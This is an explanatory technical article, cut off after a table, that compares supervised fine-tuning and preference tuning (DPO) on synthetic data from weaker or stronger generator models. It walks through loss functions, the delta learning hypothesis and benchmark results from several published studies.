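# Why supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data can lower benchmark scores when preference tuning on the same data does not

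## What do supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning each teach a model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning both further train a language model that has already learned to predict ordinary text. SFT teaches the model to reproduce given responses token by token, while preference tuning teaches it to favour one response over another to the same prompt. Developers now run both largely on synthetic data, meaning responses written by other models. In several experiments, SFT on such responses lowered an already tuned chat model's benchmark scores, while training the same model to prefer them over worse responses raised its scores. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects from one dataset, whose responses all came from models weaker than the ones being trained. The two methods can use the same text, but they differ in their loss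 function, the quantity that training reduces.

### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one, appends it and runs the model again until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

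$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before it. For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. If a chat model answers an arithmetic question correctly 90% of the time, responses with the right answer have 90% of the total probability for that prompt. Training moves probability from some responses to others. Long responses have extremely small probabilities, so practitioners use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

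### From base model to chat model

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent recipe in full, for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly crawled text, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and then trained them further to extend the length of text they can handle. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in answering people.

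Three more stages turn the base model into a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses one response per prompt, while preference tuning uses two, one chosen and one rejected. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks and earns a reward only when its output passes a check, for example when its final answer is correct or its program passes the tests. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, these stages took about nine days out of 56.

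In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) put Meta's Llama 3.1 base models through the same three stages and published the scores after each. The 8-billion-parameter (8B) version averaged 60.6 over twelve benchmarks after SFT, 64.7 after preference tuning and 65.1 after RLVR. The order matters here because nobody disputes that a base model needs SFT. The puzzle is why scores can fall when a model that has already had SFT gets more of it.

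People used to write the responses for SFT and make the comparisons for preference tuning. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, models began to replace them when GPT-4-class models arrived, because earlier models were too unreliable to write or grade training data. Synthetic responses cost far less than human ones, and developers can generate them to target a particular skill. Synthetic data has almost entirely replaced human data for SFT, but less so for preference tuning. Academic work finds synthetic comparisons about as good as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human comparisons as a competitive asset.

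The Tülu 3 pipeline used synthetic data for both kinds of tuning. For SFT, Lambert and colleagues kept existing responses by people or frontier models and had GPT-4o write many of the missing ones. For preference tuning, they drew responses from a pool of 22 models and used GPT-4o as an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores responses. It rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The model that writes a response is called the generator, and the model being trained is called the student. A response from any model other than the student is off-model data.

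### The SFT loss

For one prompt and one response, the SFT loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the student assigns to the response's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the student's adjustable weights. The loss is the same as in pre-training, except that trainers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. A token to which the student gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.99 adds 0.01. The formula has no term for quality, so wrong digits and verbal tics count in the same way as right digits and facts.

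Averaged over everything the generator might write, this loss becomes a cross-entropy, and it splits in two. With $q$ for the generator's distribution:

$$H(q, \pi_\theta) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term is the generator's own randomness, which training the student doesn't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. So, as Lambert notes, minimising the SFT loss on a fixed generator's output is the same as minimising the divergence from generator to student. The loss is lowest when the student's distribution matches the generator's.

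Matching the generator helps if the generator is better at everything, but it can hurt on questions where the student is better. Suppose the generator answers a question correctly 70% of the time and the student 90% of the time and, for simplicity, that there is only one right response and one wrong one. The student's average loss on the generator's responses is $-(0.7 \ln 0.9 + 0.3 \ln 0.1)$, about 0.76. If the student's accuracy drops to 70%, the loss falls to its minimum, about 0.61, so the training curve looks healthy even though the student has got worse at the question. Real runs push the student in the same direction but stop well short of this limit, because they use finite data and small steps. Filtering out wrong responses changes $q$, and therefore the distribution the student is trained toward.

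A model also learns small faults from its fine-tuning data. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned the Mistral 7B base model on 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The resulting chat model tended to capitalize words incorrectly and to begin answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The researchers traced both faults to the data, corrected the capitals in about 5% of it, and filtered the set down to about 200,000 dialogues.

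### The DPO loss

Preference tuning grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the student's predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO is now the most used method in the experiments on this question.

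Their derivation starts from a known result. The best possible solution to the penalised problem is

$$\pi^* = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot e^{\,r/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the price of drifting, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student as it stood at the start, normally the model that came out of SFT. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. In the usual statistical model of comparisons, Bradley–Terry, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss in terms of the student's own probabilities:

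$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each log-ratio measures how much the student's probability of giving a response has risen or fallen since the start of training.

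In an example with $\beta = 1$, the student and reference are identical before training, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. After some training steps, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +0.2 (it is 22% more likely than before) and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −0.3 (26% less likely). The margin is now 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, and the loss has dropped to about 0.47.

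Log-ratios of −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one would give the same DPO loss of 0.47, although both responses have become less likely. Under SFT, making the chosen response less likely would raise the loss. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it doesn't train the model to match the generator's distribution. Its gradient pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, so the effects of faults they share tend to cancel.

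A small $\beta$ lets training move the student much further from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios have to differ by 5, rather than by 0.5 as at $\beta = 1$, before the loss falls to 0.47. Lambert and colleagues tried several values on one preference dataset with the other settings fixed, starting from a student that averaged 55.7. At $\beta = 2$ the average fell to 46.8. At 5, 10 and 15 it was 53.4, 55.2 and 55.7, so the largest value left the score unchanged. The same pairs could also raise the score: training at $\beta = 5$ for one pass over the data instead of three gave 57.3, the best result.

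Those trials used the length-normalised form of DPO. A long response has more tokens over which to build up a large log-ratio, so length can dominate the margin. The fix is to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

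Values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable between plain and length-normalised DPO. For a 500-token response, a $\beta$ of 5 in the length-normalised loss is equivalent to 0.01 in plain DPO, where 0.1 is common. Geng and colleagues use the length-normalised loss in all their DPO runs, with $\beta$ at 5 or 10.

### What the benchmarks measure, and how precisely

Five tests recur in this literature. The scores below, in per cent, are those of the 8B Tülu 3 model after each stage.

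| Benchmark | What it measures | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge, by multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | Obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs" | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
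| AlpacaEval 2 | How often an LLM judge prefers the response to a baseline model's, corrected for length | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |

AlpacaEval 2 is the only one of the twelve benchmarks that scores a judge's preference instead of a correct answer, and its score changes the most. Its 21-point gain under DPO accounts for over two fifths of the 4.1-point rise in the twelve-benchmark average, so that average can rise substantially without the student gaining any knowledge.

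Small changes in a benchmark score also need care because they may be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a fraction $s$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. This is 0.7 points for a score of 42% on MATH's 5,000 questions, and about 3 points for 80% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. The error on a difference between two models is larger, so two MATH scores with errors of 0.7 each have to be roughly two points apart for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models question by question reduces this error, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Averaging over many benchmarks also reduces it.

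Scores also vary because of randomness in training. Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Five runs of the 8B model had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, while three runs of the 70B model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A one-point gain would therefore be well outside the seed variation for the 8B model but within it for the 70B model. For their main post-training recipe, Geng and colleagues followed Tülu 3 in keeping the best of five seeds, which will usually make a method look slightly better than it is.

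### An early case: Zephyr

Running SFT and then DPO, both on synthetic data, goes back at least to Zephyr in 2023. Tunstall and colleagues first ran SFT on dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written responses scored by GPT-4. They used the top-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

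"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" also tests what each stage contributes. With SFT alone, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, and won 85.7% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval. Adding one pass of DPO on UltraFeedback raised these scores to 7.00 and 86.1%. Adding a second round of SFT instead, on UltraFeedback's top-scoring responses, lowered them to 6.19 and 78.5%. When DPO was applied directly to the base model, the scores were only 4.76 and 30.8%, because the model never properly learned the chat format and kept writing past the end of its answers.

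The second round of SFT lowered the AlpacaEval score by seven points, although Tunstall and colleagues wrote that it made no impact. That fall is far outside the uncertainty of about 1.2 to 1.4 points they report for each score, whereas DPO's gain of 0.4 on the same test is well within it. DPO also raised the MT-Bench score, but GPT-4 graded that test and had also scored the responses in the preference data, so part of the rise may come from the model learning to produce responses that GPT-4 scores highly.

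## What happens when the same weak responses are used for both methods?

Zephyr's scores fell after a second round of SFT on the top-scoring responses from a pool that included GPT-4's, so weak data can't explain the drop. Responses from models weaker than the student should do more harm, and it isn't obvious that preference tuning could learn anything useful from them. Geng and colleagues tested this by removing the strong models' responses from UltraFeedback, the dataset Zephyr used for DPO, and training on the rest with both methods.

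### Responses from weaker chatbots

The students were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two finished chat models from Meta. To decide which generators were weaker, Geng and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses. In March 2025 the 3B student was rated 1103 and the 8B student 1176. Geng and colleagues dropped the three models rated above 1100, which were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and WizardLM-70B. Fourteen models remained, including Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The highest-rated of these was Vicuna-33B, at 1091.

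The preference pairs in UltraFeedback-Weak were built from GPT-4's scores, much as Zephyr's were. SFT used only the chosen response from each pair, while DPO used both responses.

| Benchmark | 8B start | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 3B start | 3B SFT | 3B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.8 | 65.7 | 72.0 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| MATH | 43.0 | 34.6 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 34.3 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K | 83.7 | 77.9 | 83.9 | 75.7 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
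| IFEval | 78.2 | 59.9 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 68.0 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.9 | 8.9 | 26.3 | 18.7 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (general reasoning) | 72.7 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 61.3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 55.1 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 50.6 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| **Average** | **63.9** | **56.1** | **64.5** | **57.8** | **54.0** | **59.0** |

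SFT lowered all eight scores for both students. The 8B model lost 7.8 points on average and ended up below the untrained 3B model. More than half of its total loss came from IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, which depend heavily on how a response is written. But it also lost 8.4 points on MATH and about 6 each on MMLU and GSM8K, so the damage went beyond style. Its general reasoning and coding scores fell by less than a point.

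DPO's gains were much smaller, at 0.6 points for the 8B model and 1.2 for the 3B model. Applying Miller's standard-error formula to each test gives an error of roughly half a point for an eight-test average, mostly because HumanEval+ has so few problems. The error on the difference between two such averages is up to about 0.8 points. The 8B model's loss under SFT is around ten times that, while its gain under DPO is smaller than the error. Most of that gain came from IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, and the other six scores rose by only 0.1 points on average. The data therefore clearly harmed the 8B model under SFT and did it no visible harm under DPO, but the evidence that it helped is weak. The 3B model's gain is somewhat more convincing.

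A badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the SFT losses, because Geng and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and number of passes for SFT. They also tried eight combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for DPO. Keeping the best of these runs may have raised the scores, which matters more for a gain of 0.6 than for a loss of 7.8.

### The delta learning hypothesis

To explain the result, Geng and colleagues proposed that a student can learn from the quality gap between two responses, which they call the delta, even when both responses are poor by its own standards. They state the hypothesis in terms of a utility $\mu(x, y)$, which is any measure of how good response $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. It could be correctness, human preference or something simpler. For a student $M$, the delta learning hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs with

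$$\mu(x, y_c) > \mu(x, y_r)$$

that meet two conditions:

1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen response is no better than what $M$ can already produce, so SFT on it hurts $M$ or at best doesn't help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference tuning on the pair improves $M$ beyond $\mu(x, y_c)$.

If $M$ starts out better than the chosen response, it is already beyond $\mu(x, y_c)$, so the second condition requires only that $M$ improve. The hypothesis is also only that such pairs exist, not that every pair with a quality gap will help, so one dataset that fails to help can't refute it. This makes it less useful to a developer than a rule for telling good pairs from bad ones would be.

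An earlier experiment went further, using pairs in which both responses were wrong. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) sampled answers from Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, discarded the correct ones, and ranked the rest by how wrong they were. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11. In most of their runs, a language model ranked the answers without seeing the right one.

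Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 such pairs. They report that up to 7.0% of answers became correct, and those that stayed wrong were up to 9.0% less wrong. The tests were small, with about 60 questions for each of three tasks and 38 for the fourth. Still, SFT on the same answers would only have trained the model to give wrong answers.

### The student's own responses as the chosen ones

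Some of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback-Weak may have been better than the student's own, because a model with a lower overall rating can still beat the student on particular prompts, and GPT-4 had picked the best response available for each prompt. DPO could have been learning from those better responses.

Geng and colleagues closed the loophole by having the student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write the chosen responses itself. It answered 50,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected responses in the same way. No judge compared the responses. Some labels are wrong because the 3B model sometimes gives the better response, but the 8B model's responses are better on average.

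| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, own responses over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's responses over its own | 63.2 |

The last row is a control that uses the same prompts, responses and loss as the row above, but with the preference labels swapped. This lowered the average by 0.7 points, so the gain from DPO depends on which response is labeled as preferred. If the gain came only from more practice on these prompts, or from some general effect of the loss, the swapped pairs should have raised scores too.

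However, this control alone can't separate the effect of a response's quality from the effect of which model wrote it. Swapping the labels changes which response is treated as better, but it also changes whether the student learns to favour its own text or another model's. Training a student towards another model's text might lower its scores slightly, whatever the text's quality. UltraFeedback-Weak is more informative here because other models wrote both responses in each pair.

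All the differences here are small, and the DPO gain of 0.4 points is within the error on an eight-test average. But the gain is fairly consistent. Seven of the eight scores rose, and seven of the eight were higher with the correct labels than with the reversed ones. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, seven or more would rise about 4% of the time. Geng and colleagues also chose their training settings by GSM8K accuracy alone, so the other seven scores didn't benefit from the selection.

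The 1.2-point loss under SFT is surprising for a different reason. The student generated these responses itself, so they didn't come from a weaker model. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to them at the expense of its broader ability. More than a third of the loss comes from HumanEval+, where the score fell from 81.6 to 78.0. That test is small enough that this drop is only about one standard error, so the overall loss is much less certain than the losses on UltraFeedback-Weak.

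### Two small models in place of GPT-4o

Meta had already preference-tuned both Llama models before releasing them, which may be one reason DPO added little. The next student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, was the 8B Tülu 3 model after SFT but before any preference tuning. The experiment tested whether weak responses could replace the preference data that the model's developers had made for it.

The original data covers about 271,000 prompts. For each prompt, Lambert and colleagues picked four models at random from their pool to write responses, and for some prompts one response came from the student itself. GPT-4o then rated the responses. The highest-rated response became the chosen one, and a lower-rated response became the rejected one. According to Geng and colleagues, the ratings cost about $10,000.

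Geng and colleagues kept the student and the prompts and replaced everything else. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote all the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct wrote all the rejected ones. They labelled the pairs with the size rule, which treats the larger model's response as better and requires no judge. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation. GPT-4o later rated the chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data.

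| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models | 63.0 |

These averages cover eleven benchmarks. The best version's gain of 6.2 points is far too large to be due to chance. About a third of it comes from AlpacaEval 2, which rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Without that test, the average gain is still about 4.4 points. The 0.4-point lead over the original data means little, particularly as the 63.4 average is the best of five random seeds. The weak responses therefore appear to have done as well as the original data.

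A generator that matches the student on average can still be much better at some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, about twice the student's 31.2, but only 31.5 on DROP, a reading test on which the student scores 61.2. DPO may therefore have passed on some of the generator's skill when it raised the student's MATH score to 42.6. Instruction following is better evidence for delta learning, because DPO raised the student's IFEval score from 71.3 to 78.6 even though the generator scores only 64.0.

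Qwen 2.5 1.5B is a more demanding test, because it averages 11.4 points below the student. Preference tuning with its responses as the chosen ones still raised the student's average by 2.1 points. Over a third of that gain is on MATH, where even this small model beats the student. The student's GSM8K score also rose, from 76.0 to 79.8, although the 1.5B model scores only 66.2.

Geng and colleagues varied other parts of the training setup to see whether the result depended on them. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and training on those labels gave an average of 62.9. Another preference-tuning method, SimPO, which doesn't use a reference model, gave 62.4. They also trained a different model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT from the Allen Institute for AI. Training on the Qwen pairs raised its score from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on the preference data made for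 that model gave 54.8.

### Grade-school arithmetic as an example

The effect on a single skill is clearest in the Llama version of the recipe. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, compare how the student's GSM8K score changed after SFT and after DPO with data from the same two generators.

| Model | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (generator) | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (generator) | 75.7 |
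| Tülu-3-8B-SFT (student) | 76.0 |
| Student after SFT on the 1B model's responses | 46.4 |
| Student after SFT on the 3B model's responses | 70.3 |
| Student after DPO, 3B responses over 1B responses | 81.5 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each of the higher scores has a standard error of a little over one point, and the changes of more than five points are much larger than that. Imitating the 1B model's responses lowered the student's score by almost 30 points, nearly to the 1B model's level. Using responses from the same 1B model as the rejected half of each pair helped produce a gain of 5.5 points.

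The result of SFT on the 3B model's responses is harder to explain. The 3B model scores only 0.3 points below the student on GSM8K, so copying it perfectly would have lowered the student's score by only that much. The student lost 5.7 points and ended up below the 3B model, so the 3B model's lower accuracy can't be the whole reason for the loss.

### A control with matched settings

Geng and colleagues tuned SFT and DPO separately. This gave each method a fair chance, but the two runs therefore differed in learning rate as well as loss. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead held the settings fixed in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*.

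The students, Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, had to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model writes a query, reads the returned passages, and either searches again or answers. Qwen3-4B produced the chosen search sessions and Qwen3-1.7B produced the rejected ones, using questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. Both generators are weaker than the students at this task. On four benchmarks of multi-step questions, Qwen3-4B averages 44.2, compared with 50.6 for Qwen3-8B and 48.0 for Tülu3-8B.

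For the control, Sun and colleagues ran SFT on only the 4B model's chosen sessions. The SFT and preference-tuning runs each made one pass over the data, with the same optimiser, peak learning rate ($10^{-5}$), learning-rate schedule and batch size (128). Both trained the same kind of LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, instead of the full weights. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks.

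| Student | Start | SFT | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.7 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Tülu3-8B | 48.7 | 43.8 | 51.3 |

Tülu3-8B lost 4.9 points under SFT. On the four multi-step benchmarks it fell to about 42.8, slightly below the 4B model whose responses it was trained on, as the student did in the GSM8K example. Qwen3-8B changed less, by 2.2 points in each direction, and all of these figures come from single runs. In a separate check by Sun and colleagues, scores on MuSiQue alone varied by about three points across three random seeds. An average over seven benchmarks should vary less, but the gap between the two methods is more certain than either of Qwen3-8B's changes alone.

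The preference-tuning method here was ORPO, not DPO. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, so it also trains the student to reproduce the chosen responses. Sun and colleagues chose it because DPO had reduced the share of correctly formatted search sessions from 97% to 83%, while ORPO kept it at 97%. This choice makes the control less relevant to DPO, but it makes the comparison with SFT cleaner because, with the data and settings matched, the two runs differ only in the preference term and the rejected responses it uses. Adding them turned a loss into a gain for both students, even though both were still trained to imitate a weaker model.

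Sun and colleagues evaluated DPO on mathematics and knowledge tests but did not run SFT for comparison. Training on pairs from three families of weaker models raised the two students' averages by 0.8 to 5.2 points. These scores warrant some caution because they include 78.2 on MATH for Tülu3-8B before any further training, whereas Lambert and colleagues measured 43.7 for their finished 8B model. A different prompt or selection of questions is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

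*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also uses the same weak responses for both methods, but one after the other. The student is first trained with SFT on responses from a 3B model, then with DPO, using those responses as the chosen ones and the student's own new responses as the rejected ones. Across the Qwen and Llama models tested, the average gain was about 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark that relies on an LLM judge. But the 3B models that generated the responses had already been trained with DPO, which raised the Qwen one's average on these benchmarks from 22.8 to 37.8. Their responses were also sampled in a way that favours tokens DPO had made more likely.

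## Does a stronger data-generating model make supervised fine-tuning safe?

Most of the benchmark drops described so far followed SFT on responses from models weaker than the student. This suggests that SFT helps when the generator is better than the student and hurts when it is worse. If so, a developer could decide whether to use SFT by comparing the two models' benchmark averages. Zephyr's second round of SFT is evidence against this rule, but its training responses came from a mix of strong and weak models. Experiments that vary the generator are a better test, and some of them support the rule.

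### Evidence for the rule

Geng and colleagues used SFT to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT separately on responses from each of six Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which ranged from 1.5B to 72B parameters. The student improved only when the generator was stronger than the student, and the gain grew steadily with the generator's strength. All six generators belong to one family, so their responses are probably similar in style, and the main difference between runs is the generator's strength.

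It is less clear how much stronger the generator has to be. Qwen 2.5 3B scores almost the same as the student on average, and the next model up has 7B parameters, so gains could begin just above the student's level or several points higher. In the GSM8K example, a generator nearly equal to the student was not enough, since imitating Llama 3.2 3B lowered the student's score.

The gains were also modest. SFT on the 72B model's responses helped less than DPO that used the 3B model's responses as the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student had less to gain from more SFT because its original SFT data already included human-written and GPT-4o responses.

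Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found the same pattern in Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that writes out a long thinking trace before it answers. They trained it on 16,500 mathematics problems. One pass of SFT on traces from s1-7B, a weaker reasoning model, lowered its scores, while one pass on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, raised them. DPO improved Nemotron-8B by similar amounts whether the chosen traces came from s1-7B or DeepSeek-R1.

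The weak generator in this experiment, s1-7B, scored far below the student. It averaged 77.1 across three easier mathematics benchmarks, compared with the student's 90.7, and 32.1 across four harder ones, compared with 56.4. The result therefore provides little evidence about generators close to the student's level.

It also has a confound. Lee and colleagues used only the DeepSeek-R1 traces that reached the right answer, but they didn't check s1-7B's answers. They had also picked problems on which DeepSeek-R1 had failed at least once, so s1-7B probably got many of them wrong. The harm from its traces could come from the wrong answers, the weaker reasoning, or both. Running SFT on only the s1-7B traces with correct answers would help separate these causes.

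### A generator that beats the student on every benchmark

The clearest evidence against the rule comes from Olmo 3. The student was a development version of the family's 7B reasoning model, Think, after its SFT stage. The generator, Qwen3-32B, outscored the student on all ten benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues ran further SFT on Qwen3-32B's traces. They also ran DPO with the same traces as the chosen responses and traces from Qwen3-0.6B, which averages only 35.1, as the rejected ones.

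| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | Student | Student after SFT | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 90.6 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 78.2 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGIEval (human entrance and licensing exams) | 90.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.0 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
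| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.9 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 89.6 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval | 87.4 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| **Average** | **83.2** | **70.3** | **64.5** | **72.9** |

SFT lowered every score and cut the average by 5.8 points even though the generator had a 12.9-point lead, so a stronger generator doesn't guarantee that SFT will help. DPO raised the average by 2.6 points, mostly through gains in mathematics, code and logic, but it lowered IFEval by 4.5 points, more than SFT did.

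Random variation in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the drops in score after SFT. Because these models sample their answers at random, Ettinger and colleagues reported the standard deviation of each score except AIME 2025 across three evaluations of the same model. It was 1.5 points for GPQA, 0.9 for IFEval and less than 0.6 for the other seven. Each of those nine drops is more than three times the standard deviation for its benchmark. These figures don't include variation between training runs, but only an unusually bad training seed would lower all ten scores this much.

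Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that Qwen3-32B's traces were weaker than the data the student had already learned from, so imitating them no longer helped. The released SFT dataset for the 7B model has about 2.3 million examples. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, wrote most of the traces for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for chat and safety. The team ran many of the programs in the code traces against test cases and used automated checks to see whether responses followed the precise instructions. For Qwen3-32B's traces, they describe only filters for topic and for mentions of other developers' models.

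The earlier data may therefore have been cleaner. It is less clear that better models generated it, at least for mathematics and code, since QwQ-32B is an older model of the same size and from the same developer as Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B also scores well on the benchmarks, so wrong answers in its traces were probably too rare to cause the entire drop in scores.

Even if the conjecture is right, it explains only why the student gained nothing, not why it lost 5.8 points. A student with nothing left to learn from a dataset should stay about where it is. This student also seems to have had plenty left to learn. Qwen3-32B had its widest lead over the student on LiveCodeBench, 22.6 points, and of the ten tests, that was also where the student lost the most, 11.9 points.

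Part of the loss may come from a change in subject matter. Mathematics and code make up about two thirds of the 7B model's released SFT data but only about a fifth of the preference data. SFT on the chosen responses therefore moved the student's training away from those subjects, which would fit the large losses on LiveCodeBench and AIME 2024. This explanation doesn't fit the student's 4.9-point loss on GPQA, because the share of science prompts had roughly doubled. These proportions are for the released datasets, which may differ somewhat from the data used to train the development model.

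### Which generators are best for a base model?

Other studies compare generators by running SFT on base models. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, compared 20 generators, most of them on the same 100,000 prompts. They tested the resulting models on two judge-scored benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table gives the average of the two scores for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest base model they trained.

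| Generator family | Student's score after SFT, by size of generator |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B: 13.7; 7B: 21.6; 14B: 21.1; 32B: 20.1; 72B: 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 14.3; 70B: 17.9; 405B: 16.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 17.5; 9B: 24.0; 27B: 25.0 |

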